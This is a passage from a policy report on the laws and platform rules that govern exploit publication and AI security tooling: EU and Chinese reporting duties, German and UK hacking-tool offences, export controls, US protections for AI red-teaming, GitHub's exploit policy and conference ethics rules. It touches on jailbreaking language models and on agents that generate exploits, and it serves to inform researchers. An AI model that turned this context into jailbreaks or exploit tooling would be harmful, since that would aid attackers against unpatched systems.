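A toolmaker can also be a manufacturer. Mondaq notes that the term includes companies that market a product under their own name, even free of charge. A company might have to report a flaw in its AI scanner if attackers exploited it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says the duty also covers open-source stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they take part in development. Markovic gives December 2027 as the start date for stewards.

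A report to the authorities doesn't make a flaw public. The platform is supposed to keep reports confidential, especially while no update exists, and the national team can delay sharing a report if a coordinated disclosure is under way. The vendor, several governments and the attackers may therefore know about a flaw that a toolmaker who uses only public attacks would still have to leave out. The flaw may become public anyway, because the manufacturer also has to inform affected users.

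The Act's wider duties, which include having a coordinated disclosure policy, apply from December 2027. They will make it easier to report flaws to many vendors but won't require finders to do so. Other governments have mostly given advice. TechInformed reports that several cyber agencies warned in 2026 guidance that long embargoes "do not necessarily reduce risk", and that the guidance creates no new legal requirement. The US, however, already requires its federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies for their internet-accessible systems.

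The Act also gives researchers little protection from prosecution. Its preamble encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but each state decides whether to do so.

### China's limits on publication

In July 2021, three Chinese authorities issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products. The rules took effect that September and require a vendor to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Unlike the European duty, this one applies whether or not anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

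The rules also bar everyone else from publishing a vulnerability before the vendor has released a fix. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must first discuss it with the vendor and notify the industry and police ministries, which assess the case. Publishing at a fixed deadline, as Project Zero does, would therefore break the rules if the vendor had not released a fix by then and the ministries had not agreed.

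A toolmaker has more freedom once a fix exists, but the rules separately ban programs made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that endanger networks. A testing tool with known exploits is probably acceptable if its purpose is authorised testing, though officials would have to agree that this is its purpose.

Researchers in China also may not give undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. Read literally, this rule stops them from taking an unanswered report to CERT/CC or selling a flaw to Mozilla's 0DIN. The rules were written for ordinary network products, so it isn't clear whether they cover jailbreaks of language models.

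Critics worry that the two-day duty gives the Chinese state a supply of unpatched flaws that its intelligence services could use. The ministry takes early notice seriously. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud employee reported Log4Shell to the foundation that maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

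### Hacking tools in Germany and the UK

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, makes it an offence to produce, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, such as gaining unauthorised access to data. Security professionals feared the law would cover their scanners. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear their complaints, but explained that a program doesn't fall under the section merely because criminals could use it. The maker must have intended a criminal use, and that intention must be visible, for example in the program's design or marketing.

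The German offence depends on a tool's purpose, so in principle it doesn't matter whether an exploit is old or new. The offence would cover a kit of well-known exploits marketed to thieves, but not a genuine testing tool that contains an undisclosed exploit.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, is stricter. It covers anyone who supplies a program intending it to be used for computer crime or believing that it is likely to be. A toolmaker with good intentions can therefore commit the offence. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider factors such as whether the program has a substantial legitimate use and whether it is widely available through ordinary commercial channels.

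An established scanner with known exploits does well on these criteria. A zero-day exploit offered to anyone does worse, because its publisher can less easily deny expecting misuse. Nobody has suggested that bikini is in Britain, but in a British court, bikini's answer that a warning would "of course not" deter anyone would count against them.

Reform in the UK has stalled. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that a cyber bill then before Parliament dealt with the resilience of services and would not protect researchers. A separate proposal for a legal defence had no date, and researchers' advocates said it would exclude bug-bounty work and developing demonstration exploits. If they are right, the defence would leave out much of what toolmakers do.

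### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 member countries, coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their control list, defining it roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take data or run outside instructions. The main control applies to software specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, but not to the exploit itself. A second control covers the technology for developing intrusion software.

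Researchers objected that they might need a licence to email a bug report to a foreign vendor. The United States proposed an especially broad version in 2015 and withdrew it after an outcry. In 2017 the members agreed that the technology control would not apply to vulnerability disclosure, which they defined as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Similar American rules took effect in 2022.

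Export controls exempt vulnerability disclosure. This exemption covers a private report to a vendor, but not the sale of an undisclosed exploit to a customer who has no part in the repair. A separate exemption covers software and information that anyone can obtain. An open-source scanner can therefore generally include both published and undisclosed exploits, while a company that sells a closed tool abroad may need a licence for them. The controls are looser for open tools, even though attackers can get these most easily, because the controls were meant to restrict private sales to abusive governments.

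The phrase "generate intrusion software" describes an AI agent that writes exploits better than it describes a collection of old exploits. A specialised commercial agent could therefore come under the control even if it ships with no attacks. A general-purpose model probably would not, because nobody designed it specially for this purpose. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was not specially designed for it.

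The US government has restricted some models by other means. *Policy Pulse* describes two cases from the summer of 2026. Export restrictions took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was held to a limited preview that ended in July after the government approved a wider release. It says officials decided both cases at their own discretion, without a new statute or public consultation. Under an executive order, agencies also had to prepare a classified test by 1 August to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to need special treatment. Neither the restrictions nor the test depends on whether a model's attacks are already public.

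### Testing AI systems in the United States

No general US law forbids publishing an exploit, known or undisclosed. Testers worry more about two laws that can apply to the testing itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

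Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, so the safe harbours some AI companies offer are still useful.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201, and one covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, rather than from section 1201. The refusal didn't make AI red-teaming illegal, but it left researchers without the explicit protection they wanted. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026.

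Even a successful petition would do little for toolmakers. These exemptions allow a person to get around a protection but don't lift the DMCA's separate ban on distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. This is the law that Niels Ferguson feared in 2001. The ban is unlikely to cover most AI scanners and testing agents, because they have other purposes. But if it does cover a tool, the tool isn't exempt just because the attack it uses is old.

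In a case before a federal appeals court in July 2026, Amazon argued that an AI agent from Perplexity is not authorised to log in with customers' own credentials when Amazon forbids it. According to *Policy Pulse*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks an agent acting for the account holder should count as authorised but calls the outcome unsettled. A ruling for Amazon could make it riskier to run a testing agent through an ordinary user account.

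### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Toolmakers also depend on whoever hosts their code. In March 2021, criminals and spies were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through flaws that Microsoft had just patched. Jang, a security researcher, posted an exploit for these flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) reports that GitHub soon removed the exploit and told Jang that it broke the site's acceptable use policies.

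Many researchers accused GitHub of censoring legitimate work to protect its owner. According to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*, GitHub replied that its policies banned exploits for vulnerabilities attackers were currently using.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The flaws were public and had a patch, and defenders use demonstration code to check whether a patch works. But thousands of organisations had not yet installed the patch, and a ready exploit would have let less skilled criminals attack them. GitHub's policy was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company would have treated an exploit for a competitor's product the same way. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* notes that people could read the policy as hostile to any project with both good and bad uses.

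GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) set out a draft of clearer rules in April and invited comments until 1 June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version three days after the deadline. As quoted by The Hacker News (2021), GitHub explicitly permits "dual-use" security technologies and research into exploits, and assumes good intentions behind such projects. It forbids using its site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. It may also step in when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver an exploit or malware to their victims.

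GitHub's test is largely separate from the known-attacks-only rule. Jang's exploit was for a published vulnerability and would satisfy the looser readings of that rule, yet GitHub removed it because attacks were under way. An exploit for a zero-day that nobody is using yet passes GitHub's test more easily, because GitHub doesn't require that the vendor know about the flaw or that a patch exist. Exploitarium, for example, grew on GitHub for days.

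The 2021 wording would probably also protect most exploits like Jang's from removal. A criminal who copies the code to another server is no longer using GitHub to deliver it, so the wording mainly lets GitHub stop attacks that download the exploit from its site as they run.

### The conferences' 2026 rules

Academic researchers build many AI security tools, and they want to publish at a small number of conferences. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules at six of them. All six reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics, but their requirements differ a lot.

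| Conference | Steps to reduce harm | Analysis of misuse | Disclosure to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required, with a list of harms that remain | Encouraged | As soon as researchers find a flaw, unless they have strong reasons to wait |
| IEEE Security and Privacy (S&P) | Required for sensitive personal data | Not a separate item until 2027 | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
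| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Follows USENIX | Follows USENIX |
| NDSS | Authors must address possible harm | Not a separate item | Authors should report or discuss a plan for high-impact flaws |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Not a separate item |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Not a separate item |

USENIX has the most detailed rules. Every paper needs an appendix on ethics in which the researchers identify everyone the work might affect, describe the possible harms and explain why they decided to do the work and to publish it. USENIX may also reject a paper if the researchers have not told the vendor about a flaw before submission and can't justify the delay, because someone else could find the same flaw in the meantime. For flaws that affect many organisations, it suggests reporting through a coordinator.

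The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section and has a committee that examines doubtful papers and can recommend rejection. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires the section only if a paper raises concerns, for example by analysing real vulnerabilities. The NDSS Symposium makes the section optional, but its reviewers can reject a paper that deals with ethics inadequately, regardless of its scientific merit.

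Under these rules, researchers who want to publish at the stricter conferences can discover a zero-day and write about it, but they have to tell the vendor. This makes part of the known-attacks-only rule compulsory for them. None of the conferences limits a tool to attacks that are already public.

A paper that uses only known attacks can meet most of the requirements through documentation alone. Suppose researchers build an agent that runs published exploits against machines in their own laboratory. They describe the isolated test network as a precaution and name companies, defenders and criminals as the groups affected. They concede that criminals could use the agent, list this as a harm they haven't prevented, and conclude that the benefits are greater. They have no new flaw to disclose, and with no human participants they usually don't need an ethics board. They can then publish the agent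 without restricting access or giving defenders any advice.

Happe and Cito expect this to happen. They doubt that the new rules will close the gap they found between recognising misuse and acting on it, even though most of the 54 papers they studied would fail the rules as written. They want conferences to ask directly about disclosure and advice for defenders. USENIX's reviewers have some power to resist a purely formal statement. Its guidelines tell authors not to make a decision first and then look for arguments to support it, and warn that the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish. But this only works if reviewers are willing to reject a technically good paper whose paperwork is in order.

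The conferences also encourage researchers to release their tools. USENIX requires authors to share their code and data when they submit a paper, unless they can justify withholding them. One acceptable reason is to keep attackers from using a method before defences are in place. ACM CCS has a similar exception. This reason is weaker for a tool built from old exploits, because patches usually exist already. Researchers who want to share such a tool only on request, as TermiAgent's makers do, may therefore have more to explain than researchers whose tool contains something new.

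The rules are least clear about jailbreaks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's disclosure requirement covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which could well include a way around a commercial model's safeguards. If reviewers read it that way, researchers who build an agent by bypassing a model's refusals will have to tell the model's provider, even if the agent attacks only publicly known flaws. The symposium's 2027 rules add that papers presenting new tools or modes of attack should discuss in detail how people could use them for harm. This addresses misuse more directly than the 2026 rules did, but researchers can still meet it with a written discussion.
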